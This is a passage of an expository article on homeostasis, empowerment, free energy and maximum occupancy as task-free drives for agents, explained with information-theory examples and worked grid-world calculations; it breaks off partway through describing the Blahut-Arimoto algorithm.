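# Empowerment, homeostasis and free energy as principles of behaviour without a task

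## The question and the concepts it needs

Empowerment, homeostasis, the free-energy principle and the maximum occupancy principle are proposals about how an agent chooses its actions when nobody has given it a task. In this literature, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a chimpanzee, a robot or a dot moving around a simulated grid. It has a body, sensors and a world, but nobody gives it instructions or awards it points.

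In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, a designer usually writes a reward function, a rule that gives the program a number after each action. The program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Psychologists contrast this kind of motive, called extrinsic, with intrinsic motivation, which is doing something for its own sake. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of two students who do the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. The distinction depends on the reason for acting, so a reward that an engineer wrote for a particular job is extrinsic even if the robot computes it on its own processor. In the formal work, an intrinsic motivation is a rule for choosing actions that the agent computes from its own situation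 rather than from a reward someone has set for a task.

### The perception-action loop

All four proposals share a picture of how an agent and its world interact. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, and the agent's sensors deliver an observation $o_t$, which may reveal the whole state or only a little of it. The agent takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the sensors deliver a new observation, and the cycle repeats. (Notation varies: Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write $S$ for the sensor and $R$ for the world, while in reinforcement learning $S$ is usually the state and $R$ the reward.)

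A box with two buttons and two lights can illustrate most of what follows. At each step the agent presses one button, and the light on the same side comes on. The observation is which light is on. The state also includes the condition of the wiring, which the agent cannot see.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It is written $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$. Examples are "always press left", "toss a coin" and "press the button under whichever light is dark". If the agent has a memory, the policy can also depend on earlier observations.

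Actions have consequences beyond the next step, so an agent that plans needs some way to weigh the near future against the far. One way is to fix a horizon, a number of steps beyond which nothing counts. Another is discounting. The reinforcement learner maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Nothing in the arithmetic requires $r_t$ to be a reward in the ordinary sense. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the same sum with a measure of information in place of the designer's payment.

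An absorbing state is one that an agent cannot leave. For example, if the fuse in the box blows and the agent cannot replace it, the agent will stay in the same dark state at every later step, whichever button it presses. In simulations, an absorbing state commonly stands for death.

### Information in a box with two buttons

The four proposals use information theory to answer questions such as how much the agent influences what it will later see. Claude Shannon founded the field in the 1940s to study communication by telephone and telegraph.

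The starting point is surprise. An event of probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an event with even odds carries 1 bit and an event with one chance in ten carries about 3.3. Entropy is the average surprise of a variable $X$ over all the values it can take:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

If the two lights come on equally often, the entropy at each step is 1 bit for an onlooker who knows nothing about the buttons. If the left light comes on nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bit, and if it always comes on, the entropy is 0 because the outcome is certain.

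Now let the onlooker see the button. Some uncertainty about the light may remain, and its average amount is the conditional entropy $H(O \mid A)$, the entropy of the observation given the action. The mutual information between action and observation is the amount of uncertainty that knowing the action removes:

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

If the wiring is reliable and the agent chooses its action by tossing a coin, $H(O)$ is 1 bit. $H(O \mid A)$ is 0 because the button determines the light, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

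Suppose faulty wiring turns on the wrong light one time in ten. The lights still come on equally often overall, so $H(O)$ is still 1 bit. But after a press of the left button, the correct light now has only a 90% chance of coming on, which leaves 0.47 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information falls to $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bit. A fault in one press out of ten removes nearly half the information because the onlooker does not know *which* presses went wrong, and so is slightly unsure about all of them.

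A third way to reach the same number uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a probability distribution $P$ lies from another distribution $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is 0 when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if $P$ allows something that $Q$ rules out. It is not a distance in the usual sense, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the answer. For the faulty box, let $Q$ be the forecast of someone who has not seen the button (one half for each light) and $P$ the forecast of someone who has seen a press on the left (0.9 and 0.1). The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is 0.53 bit; in the other direction it is 0.74. Mutual information is the average of the first kind of divergence over all the actions, or, in the general form that Belikov gives,

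$$I(A;O) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a,o) \,\|\, p(a)\,p(o)\big)$$

that is, the divergence of the true joint distribution from the one that would hold if actions and observations had nothing to do with each other.

So far the agent has tossed a fair coin. Mutual information depends on that choice. An agent that presses left three times in four gets only 0.81 bit through the reliable box and 0.41 through the faulty one, and an agent that always presses left gets nothing through either, since its presses never vary. To describe the box and leave the agent's habits out of it, one takes the best case over all the ways of choosing the action:

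$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O)$$

This is the channel capacity. For a channel with two inputs and two outputs that errs with probability $f$ either way, MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives it as

$$C(f) = 1 - H_2(f), \qquad H_2(f) = f\log_2\tfrac{1}{f} + (1-f)\log_2\tfrac{1}{1-f}$$

which is 1 bit for the reliable box and 0.53 for the faulty one. At $f = 0.5$ the lights ignore the buttons and the capacity is 0. At $f = 1$ it is back to 1 bit: wiring that is always crossed is as good as wiring that is never crossed, for anyone who knows about it.

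Capacity also has a practical meaning. An agent sending a message through the faulty box could press each button three times and take a majority vote of the lights, which cuts the error from 10% to about 3% but uses three presses for every bit. More repetition would reduce the error further, but the rate of transmission would fall towards zero. Shannon proved that, with a good enough code and long enough messages, the error can be made as small as one likes at any rate below the capacity, which here is roughly 53 bits for every hundred presses.

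Less symmetrical worlds have no simple formula for the capacity, so researchers compute it iteratively. The standard method, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, starts with a nonzero probability for every action. It measures how far each action's distribution of outcomes diverges from the average distribution across actions, shifts probability towards the actions that diverge most, and repeats the process with the new probabilities.

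An agent can be both the sender and the receiver of a message. MacKay gives the example of a disk drive, a channel where whoever writes a file reads it back later from the same spot. An agent that acts and then observes is in a similar position, with the world in place of the disk.

For capacity to stand for influence, the actions must also be chosen independently of everything else. Mutual information is symmetric, $I(A;O) = I(O;A)$, so it does not separate causes from effects. Suppose the buttons are dead and the lights alternate on a timer, while the agent happens to press left and right in the same rhythm. Presses and lights match perfectly, although the agent controls nothing. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) handles this by drawing the loop as a causal network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, in which a random source unconnected with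 anything else picks the actions. Any dependence of the sensor readings on those random picks must then come through the agent's actions. In the timer example there is no such dependence, so the capacity is 0.

### Why anyone wanted a universal drive

The search for a task-free rule had a biological motive and an engineering one. The biological motive is that evolution gives an organism very little feedback. An animal lives or dies, breeds or fails to, and that outcome contains almost no information about which of its many thousands of actions were good. Klyubin and colleagues add that populations are small compared with the number of possible behaviours, and that a single wrong action can be fatal, so natural selection cannot have tested a response to every situation. Organisms therefore need stand-ins for fitness that they can use immediately, such as pain. Salge and colleagues give the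 example of an animal that touches fire and moves away because of the pain, without working out its risk of dying.

Pain is a specialised stand-in, and Klyubin and colleagues wanted to know whether there could be a general one. They had in mind a quantity that an agent could compute from what happens within a few steps of where it is, with the same definition for any body in any world. Their examples are the sugar around a bacterium, the rank of a chimpanzee in its group and the money in a person's bank account. These have no common unit, but more of each gives an organism more options. A drive towards options might guide an organism wherever it has no specialised drive yet, and evolution might later turn the useful parts of that guidance into specialised drives.

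The argument shows that evolution needs stand-ins, but not that one of them must be a universal drive. Hunger, fear and pain are already stand-ins, and enough specific drives like these might be sufficient without a general one. Klyubin and colleagues leave room for this, since they propose their quantity for cases where no strong inborn drive takes over. Belikov argues only that, because nature supplies no reward function, evolution must have produced intrinsic preferences of some kind; which kind is an empirical question.

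Engineers came to the question because rewards are hard to write. An expert has to write a reward function for each task, and a robot that has learned to grasp a round object may be unable to grasp a square one. Many natural rewards are also sparse. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an example from Aubret and colleagues, the player scores only by picking up an object or leaving a room. A program that presses keys at random will almost never do either, so it has nothing to learn from. The designer can add smaller rewards along the way, but these often produce unintended behaviour, and writing them is sometimes as hard as solving the task. For example, rewarding a robot for each step nearer to its goal in a building requires knowing the shortest path, which is what the robot was supposed to find.

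These drives differ from curiosity in the technical sense, where an agent earns an internal reward for novelty or for observations it failed to predict. This reward fades as the world becomes familiar, whereas an agent driven to stay warm or to keep its options open still has a reason to prefer some states to others when it has nothing left to learn. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because active inference includes a term for gathering information.

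### Four answers

Under the homeostatic view, an agent acts to keep vital quantities such as energy and temperature within the range it can survive. Under the empowerment view, it seeks states in which the channel from its actions to its later sensor readings has a large capacity. Proponents of the free-energy principle describe any system that persists as minimising an upper bound on its surprise, and they build a theory of action, active inference, on this idea. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes an active inference agent as aiming for states that are informative and agree with its prior preferences, the outcomes it expects and therefore seeks. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) sets out the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent maximises the entropy of its future paths of actions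 and states.

Researchers disagree on whether these principles are rivals. The 2022 paper presents maximum occupancy as an alternative to empowerment and to the free-energy principle, while *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats all three as versions of one idea. If they reduce to one another, then with the right settings they should produce the same behaviour in the same world. For an agent placed between the reliable box and the faulty one, they should agree on whether it goes to the reliable box and whether, once there, it keeps pressing buttons or merely stays able to press them.

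A second dispute concerns the settings that each principle requires. A homeostatic agent needs a range to stay within, and an active inference agent needs prior preferences. Empowerment and maximum occupancy need no target, but somebody still has to choose the sensors, the list of actions, and the horizon or discount factor, and a critic can ask whether those choices implicitly specify a task. Engineers can also ask whether an agent that keeps its options open does better when it is later given a task.

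People, animals and even neurons in a dish might behave *as if* they followed one of these principles without computing anything like it. Salge and colleagues claim only this "as if" version for organisms. Most organisms also share their world with others. If two agents press the buttons of the same box, each agent's presses are noise in the other's channel.

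## Homeostasis and the regulation of vital quantities

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word *homeostasis* in the 1920s for the body's regulation of its vital quantities, building on Claude Bernard's nineteenth-century work on the fluids that surround the body's cells. Cannon described how the body corrects departures from its normal state. A mammal in the cold, for example, narrows the blood vessels in its skin, shivers and burns more fuel. But the body cannot correct every deficit internally. A dehydrated animal cannot make the water it lacks, so it has to find some.

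The case for treating homeostasis as the root of behaviour is that an animal dies if its temperature or blood sugar goes too far out of range, so animals in any surviving lineage must act in ways that usually prevent this. This view also explains why food attracts an animal before a meal but not after it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) identifies a circularity in behaviourist psychology, in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. Homeostasis avoids this circularity because a physiologist can measure whether an animal's internal state is stable without knowing what the animal seeks.

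### Ashby's homeostat

The reflexes Cannon described are already correct at birth. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a system could find the right corrections without having them built in. In 1948 he made a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate an answer. It had four units, each with a needle that could swing to either side of a central position. The needle positions stood for what Ashby called essential variables, the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to stay alive. Each unit sent a current to the others, so the movement of each needle affected the rest.

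Ashby called the machine's method ultrastability. It uses a fast feedback loop and a slow one. In the fast loop, the needles push on one another through the existing wiring. With some wirings a disturbed needle settles back to the centre, and with others it swings to the end of its range. The slow loop does nothing while the needles stay within set limits. If a needle goes outside its limits and stays there, a switch in its unit steps to a new connection, with values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If the needle is still outside its limits under the new wiring, the switch steps again. When a wiring brings all the needles back within limits, the switching stops and that wiring stays in place. Ashby could reverse one of the connections by hand, which turned a stabilising push into a destabilising one, and the machine would switch connections until it was stable again.

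No part of the homeostat represents the problem or works out a solution. This makes ultrastability very general, but also slow. Each switch had 25 positions, so four of them gave 390,625 combinations. Suppose an organism has 20 needs and a random wiring has an even chance of satisfying each. If it must satisfy all 20 at once, the search takes about a million tries on average. If it can satisfy one need at a time and keep each wiring that works, the search takes about 40. Ashby concluded that a large adaptive system must consist of parts that can adapt more or less separately. The homeostat also has no memory of earlier solutions, and a real animal might not survive many random trials.

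Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, sets a limit on any regulator, however it finds its responses. Let $D$ be the disturbance, $R$ the regulator's response and $E$ the resulting value of the essential variable. Assume that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different results. Then

$$H(E) \;\ge\; H(D) - I(D;R) \;\ge\; H(D) - H(R)$$

The proof uses the fact that the result identifies the disturbance once the response is known, so $H(E \mid R) = H(D \mid R) = H(D) - I(D;R)$. Knowing the response cannot increase uncertainty about the result on average, so $H(E) \geq H(E \mid R)$.

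For example, eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits. A regulator with only two responses can remove at most 1 bit, so at least 2 bits of variation reach the essential variable. To hold that variable perfectly steady, the regulator needs eight responses and must match each one to its disturbance, since $I(D;R)$ is zero if the responses are random. Matching them requires information about the environment. Keramati and Gutkin cite a later theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, as a reason to expect learning to be part of homeostasis.

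### Reward as the reduction of a need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning replaces Ashby's random switching with the trial-and-error learning that reinforcement learners use. Keramati and Gutkin describe the internal state as a list of quantities $H = (h_1, \dots, h_N)$, such as glucose and temperature. Each has a set point $h_i^*$, its target value. The drive is the distance from the set point:

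$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are constants that shape the curve. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The simplest case has one quantity and the drive |target − level|. Let the target be 10 and let a meal add 3. At level 4, the meal reduces the drive from 6 to 3, for a reward of +3. At level 9, it raises the level to 12 and the drive from 1 to 2, for a reward of −1. This reward is negative because the drive treats excess as a need, as it does a deficit. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also considers a one-sided drive that counts only deficits, since a sated animal does not usually try to make itself hungrier. With that drive, the meal at level 9 earns +1, and a meal eaten above level 10 earns nothing.

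The simple drive is flawed as a model of appetite because the meal is worth +3 at both level 4 and level 7. Squaring the distance makes the meal worth 27 at level 4 and 9 at level 7, so hunger increases the value of food. Keramati and Gutkin therefore choose $n > m > 1$. Below the set point, this choice makes rewards larger for larger meals and for greater deprivation, though each extra mouthful adds less than the last. The agent therefore avoids risk, preferring frequent small deviations to rare large ones. A severe need also reduces the reward from satisfying a different one, which fits evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

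Their main theoretical result connects reward to stability. For a path of $w$ steps that starts from a given state and ends at the set point,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{w-1}\gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

Because the starting drive is fixed, if $\gamma < 1$ the path that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted deviation. Suppose an agent is at level 4, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the simple drive. If it eats two meals in a row, starting immediately, its discounted reward is $3 + 2.7 = 5.7$. If it waits one step first, the reward is only $2.7 + 2.43 = 5.13$, because it spends longer away from the set point.

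Both conditions matter. Without discounting, each path earns 6, and so would one that came close to starvation before returning. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason why animals discount the future. The path must also end at the set point. If it ends at a deviation $D_w$, the total falls by a further $\gamma^w D_w$, which equals the penalty for staying at that deviation for ever. An agent that dies of hunger therefore scores no worse than one that stays alive at the same level of hunger indefinitely, unless the designer adds a separate penalty for death.

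### Thirst, alcohol and overeating

Keramati and Gutkin tested the model against a 1960s experiment on thirst. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. The first group pecked the yellow key more and more, then stopped as their thirst went away. The second group never developed a habit of pecking it, although water in the stomach relieves thirst just as well.

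This result is hard to explain if reward is the relief of a need. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate the relief, and computes its reward from that estimate. Simulated agents with this rule reproduced both groups' behaviour. But the programmers set the estimate to zero for water delivered to the stomach, so the result for the group that received water that way follows from an assumption. The simulation is more informative about the rise and fall of pecking in the first group, because an ordinary reinforcement learner would explain only the rise, and a simple thermostat-like controller only the fall.

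Their account of overeating has a similar weakness, because it adds a constant bonus $T$ to the reward for very palatable food without explaining where the bonus comes from. The model does reproduce overeating. With the bonus, simulated agents that started 50 units below the set point settled above it. For a squared drive and a portion of size $K$, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$.

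The best evidence for the learning part of the theory concerns tolerance to alcohol. An injection of ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reanalysed, rats received the injection once a day after a distinctive cue, and the experimenters measured their temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes later. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

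In the simulation, each agent received a cue an hour before ethanol and could respond by starting to warm up or by doing nothing. On average across 500 agents, they chose to warm up increasingly often. Warming up temporarily moves a healthy agent away from its set point, so an agent that corrected only present errors would never choose it. An agent that adds up discounted rewards over the next day will choose it, because the larger deviation ethanol would otherwise cause would lose it more reward than warming up does.

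### Allostasis

Regulation in advance of need is called allostasis, a term Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced in the 1980s. They argued that a healthy body varies its quantities rather than holding them constant. Blood pressure, for instance, rises and falls through the day with the demands the brain expects. On this view, the body normally regulates itself by prediction, because waiting for an error and then correcting it is inefficient.

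Allostatic and homeostatic theories disagree about whether set points move. In the allostatic model, as Keramati and Gutkin present it, an expected demand shifts the set point, and the resulting error triggers a response. In their own model the set point stays fixed, and the agent accepts a small error now to avoid a larger one later. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to fever. An infected body lets its temperature rise above its set point because the heat helps return the immune system to its normal state. A learner with two linked quantities and fixed set points can learn to accept an error in one to correct the other.

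Records of body temperature alone will not easily separate the two accounts, since both allow temperature to rise before the ethanol. Keramati and Gutkin instead propose testing whether an animal can learn an action such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold. Their agents can learn any action that works, whereas they read allostasis as a theory of reflexes. An animal that learned to press the lever would be evidence against a purely reflexive theory, but not against a broader allostatic theory that included learned behaviour. That broader theory would be hard to tell apart from Keramati and Gutkin's.

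### Simulated bodies

Later researchers have combined the same reward with deep learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) simulated a four-legged animal that had to control eight joints, walk to red and blue food, and balance two nutrients. The animal died if either nutrient went too far from its set point. The reward was the reduction in drive, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture.

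Animals compromise in three known ways when the only food available has the wrong balance of two nutrients. Some stop eating when their intake is as close as possible to the ideal for both. Others eat until the excess of one nutrient equals the shortage of the other, or eat the right amount of one and ignore the second. The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns with the same reward function and different metabolisms. For the third pattern, the programmers made the body discard one nutrient immediately, which nearly builds the result into the model. Perhaps the more important result is that a simulated animal could learn to walk and forage at all from internal rewards.

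An agent can also learn to search for food without a reward for curiosity. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, Yoshida (2025) gave an agent three levers, one of which delivered food nine times in ten. The food had a 1% chance of moving at each step. The agent lost 0.05 units of energy per step, gained 0.12 from a meal, and died if its energy went 1 unit above or below the set point, so without food it had about 20 steps to live. A simple agent that sensed only its energy level did not survive long. A comparison agent with a memory, which also received its last action and last reward as inputs, soon reached the limit of 2,000 steps. Yoshida's own design had a memory too, but it sensed only its energy level and last action, with no direct signal of reward. It learned less efficiently than the comparison agent, but it outlived the simple one and learned to try other levers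 when the food moved. This supports a suggestion by Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, that exploration could arise from homeostasis in a network with suitable internal dynamics.

### The sated agent

Homeostasis predicts that an agent will act to correct a deficit. At the set point the drive is zero, so no action can bring an immediate reward, and the agent should act only to prevent a future deficit. This can leave much of its time free. In Yoshida's lever task, an agent that always knew where the food was would have to pull a lever on about 46% of steps to replace the energy it used, and could rest on the other 54%.

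Critics object that a principle like this produces inert agents. Children play after lunch, and well-fed animals explore. If an engineer gave a homeostatic robot a reliable power supply, it would have nothing to do. Keramati and Gutkin concede part of this, since they say that extending the theory to rewards such as novelty and company, which have no obvious set point, remains a key challenge. (The free-energy principle faces a related objection, the dark-room problem.)

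One reply is that real bodies are never sated for long. Mini, a physical robot in *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, acts to correct internal deficits such as hunger, fatigue and boredom. Over 300 time steps it raised its well-being from 50 to around 90 out of 100, but it could not reach 100 because it could correct only one deficit at a time while the others grew. Needs can also conflict. In the simulated world of *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), an agent has to enter water to drink, which uses up its oxygen, so drinking for too long is fatal. Scarce resources also led simulated foragers in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) to plan ahead.

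These examples show that homeostatic agents can be busy in a demanding world, but the objection was about an undemanding one. Mini's boredom also partly sidesteps the objection, because it defines inactivity as a deficit. An engineer can always add another need in this way, but then the theory no longer predicts which needs an agent will have.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested what happens when a program can satisfy its needs with a single action. The program had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned a reward for finishing and smaller rewards for relieving three growing needs by seeing new views, handling objects and opening doors. With these rewards, it learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs. When Metoyer added an action that reset all the needs to zero, it learned the task in 2 of 80. It then chose among its actions almost at random rather than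 becoming still.

The reward still favoured finishing the task. By the same identity that Keramati and Gutkin used, relief could never yield more than the starting drive of 0.75, while the best routes to the goal yielded at least 1.46 in total. A perfect planner would have reset its needs once or twice and then finished the task, but the learning algorithm failed to find this solution. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in all 20 runs of one version. The experiment therefore shows that a learner with an easy source of relief may never discover what else it could do, but not that homeostatic rewards favour idleness.

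In the late 1990s the German physicist Ralf Der and his colleagues proposed a more radical answer, homeokinesis, in which the agent maintains a kind of movement instead of a fixed state. The robot has a controller and a simple model that predicts its next sensor reading. If the controller merely minimised the prediction error $\xi$, the robot could succeed by standing still, since a motionless robot is easy to predict. Der's controller instead uses the model to work backwards, and minimises the error in reconstructing the *previous* reading from the present one. With a single sensor this error is roughly

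$$E = \left(\frac{\xi}{L}\right)^2$$

where $L$ is the factor by which the robot's reaction multiplies a small change in the reading. A robot that damps every disturbance has a small $L$ and therefore a large $E$. To reduce $E$, the controller makes the robot more sensitive. Once $L$ exceeds 1 at the resting position, any small disturbance grows and the robot starts to move. The limited strength of its motors keeps the movement from growing without end, and the $\xi$ in the numerator favours movements that the model can predict. Der's simulated robots developed rolling, swinging and crawling in this way, without a goal or a reward for any of them.

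Homeokinesis solves the problem of inertness by dropping the essential variables, so a robot that followed it alone would play until its battery ran out. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, keep the essential variables and lengthen the time horizon. Even a sated agent will face needs that it cannot yet foresee, and they argue that the best preparation is to have as much control over its surroundings as possible. The agent would then have a reason to act even when its current needs are met, but the quantity it would be increasing is its empowerment. Maximising empowerment may also produce regulation, since an agent that does so can keep a pole balanced without anyone having made the upright position a set point.

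## Empowerment as the drive to keep options open

A homeostatic agent values food because it lacks energy. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed that an agent might value food, and much else, for the options it opens. If sugar, social rank and money all open options, an agent could measure its options directly and move towards states that offer more, instead of having a separate drive towards each.

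The board game Othello offers a precedent, as a player does well by seeking positions with many legal moves, a quantity players call mobility. But the number of available actions is a poor measure of control, because an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has no control over what happens.

It is also unclear which results should count as different. In another paper from 2005, Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. Someone who looks only at the page sees the same result, but the reader feels a different hand move. Klyubin and colleagues therefore count only the differences that show up in the agent's own sensors. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, that ability adds nothing to the patient's options.

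### What an agent could do

Suppose an agent in state $s$ carries out a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n = (A_t, \dots, A_{t+n-1})$, and then reads its sensors. Its $n$-step empowerment is the channel capacity from the sequence to that reading:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, O_{t+n} \mid s_t = s)$$

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over whole action sequences. With five actions and $n = 2$, for example, there are 25 sequences. The horizon is $n$, so anything the agent could affect only after $n$ steps makes no difference to the score.

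In this definition the agent commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance and does not check its sensors along the way, which engineers call open-loop control. This simplifies the calculation, because a programmer can treat each sequence as one large action, but it can understate the agent's control when the world is noisy. A driver who watches the road can reliably reach more places than one who plans every turn and then drives blindfolded. Salge and colleagues cite an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which feedback increased empowerment, though they expect the difference to be small in most settings.

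Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its situation, which Klyubin and colleagues call the context. Take the box with two buttons and two lights, and suppose that its wiring is straight on half of all days and crossed on the other half. An agent that cannot tell which kind of day it is has an empowerment of 0, because each button is equally likely to turn on either light. An agent that knows the wiring has 1 bit on every day. In general, contextual empowerment is the average over contexts,

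$$\mathfrak{E}(C) = \sum_c p(c)\, \mathfrak{E}(c)$$

and it is never lower than the empowerment of an agent that ignores the context.

The maximum in the definition describes what the agent *could* do. Klyubin and colleagues suggest imagining the agent's body as an empty shell with its controller removed. The capacity is a property of the shell and its surroundings, so two agents with the same body in the same place have the same empowerment, even if one is busy and the other asleep. One can call this quantity potential empowerment to distinguish it from the control that an agent's actual behaviour achieves.

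Empowerment scores states but does not specify how an agent should act, so researchers usually add a greedy rule in which the agent always takes the action that leads to the next state with the highest empowerment. The action probabilities that achieve the channel capacity serve only to measure that capacity, and the agent never has to follow them.

### Counting cells on a grid

In a world without chance, the calculation reduces to counting. Each sequence then has exactly one result, so $H(O \mid A^n) = 0$ and the mutual information equals the entropy of the results. That entropy is greatest when all the possible results are equally likely, so

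$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 (\text{number of distinguishable results})$$

Consider an agent on a square grid that can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. Its sensor reports its position, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. On open floor it can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps. Walls reduce the number:

| Position | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
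| Beside a straight wall | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| In an absorbing state | 1 result, 0 bits | 1 result, 0 bits |

The two-step figure for open floor shows why the definition includes a maximum. Five of the 25 sequences bring the agent back to its starting cell, while only one takes it two cells north. If the agent picked all sequences with equal probability, the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. To reach 3.70 bits, it has to choose sequences that share an end cell with others less often.

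The last row shows how an agent can avoid death without a penalty for dying. Klyubin and colleagues assume that once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment is also 0 for an agent that is paralysed or locked in a cell too small to move in, so the measure does not distinguish these states from death.

If the agent starts in the corner of an empty five-by-five room and follows the greedy rule with a two-step horizon, it walks to the central cell and stays there. This is the only cell from which it can reach 13 cells, including its own, so any move would lower its score. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, compare this kind of behaviour to a goalkeeper standing in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick. It is a sensible way to prepare for an unknown demand, but it also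 means that an empowered agent can be as inert as a homeostatic agent whose needs are met, once it has found the best position within its reach.

Klyubin and colleagues added a box to the grid. With a horizon of five steps, an agent on open floor could reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A box that the agent could not move blocked some routes and lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box and perceive its position, empowerment near the box rose as high as 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 220 combinations of agent and box positions. When it could push the box but not perceive it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box. The formula was the same in each case and gave the box no special value.

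They also computed the empowerment of every cell in a 100-cell maze. With a ten-step horizon, cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. An agent that looked only ten steps ahead could thus find cells central to the whole maze. Salge and colleagues warn that this relation cannot hold everywhere, because something just beyond the horizon could completely change how central a cell is.

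A horizon can also be too long. With a horizon of 100 steps, they note, the agent could reach any cell of such a maze from any other, so every cell would have the same score and the agent would have no reason to prefer one. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". The score can guide the agent only if the agent's powers are limited relative to its world.

### Noise and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

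Suppose the floor is slippery, so that on one step in five the world replaces the agent's chosen action with one drawn at random from all five. On open floor, the agent then gets the result it intended 84% of the time and each of the other four results 4% of the time. By symmetry, the best input gives each action the same probability, and the one-step empowerment is

$$\log_2 5 - H(0.84,\, 0.04,\, 0.04,\, 0.04,\, 0.04) = 2.32 - 0.95 = 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

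The agent can still reach five cells, but not reliably. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states, which here is $2^{1.37}$, or about 2.6. Given a choice between this open floor and a dry corner, where empowerment is 1.58 bits, an agent should prefer the corner. Other agents can also be a source of noise. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, simulated agents avoided collisions because coming close to an unpredictable neighbour lowered their empowerment.

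In a slippery corner, symmetry no longer determines how often the agent should choose each action. Staying put and the two moves into walls all leave the agent in the same cell unless it slips, so it should choose each of them less often than the two moves that lead elsewhere. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the right probabilities. It needs the probability $p(o \mid a)$ of each result given each action, and it starts from any nonzero action probabilities $p_0(a)$. Each round $k$ then has three steps.

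1. Average the results over the current action probabilities: $q_k(o) = \sum_a p_k(a)\, p(o \mid a)$.
2. For each action, calculate how far its own results diverge from that average:

$$d_k(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a)}{q_k(o)}$$

3. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d_k(a)}$, and divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to one:

$$p_{k+1}(a) = \frac{p_k(a)\, 2^{d_k(a)}}{\sum_{a'} p_k(a')\, 2^{d_k(a')}}$$

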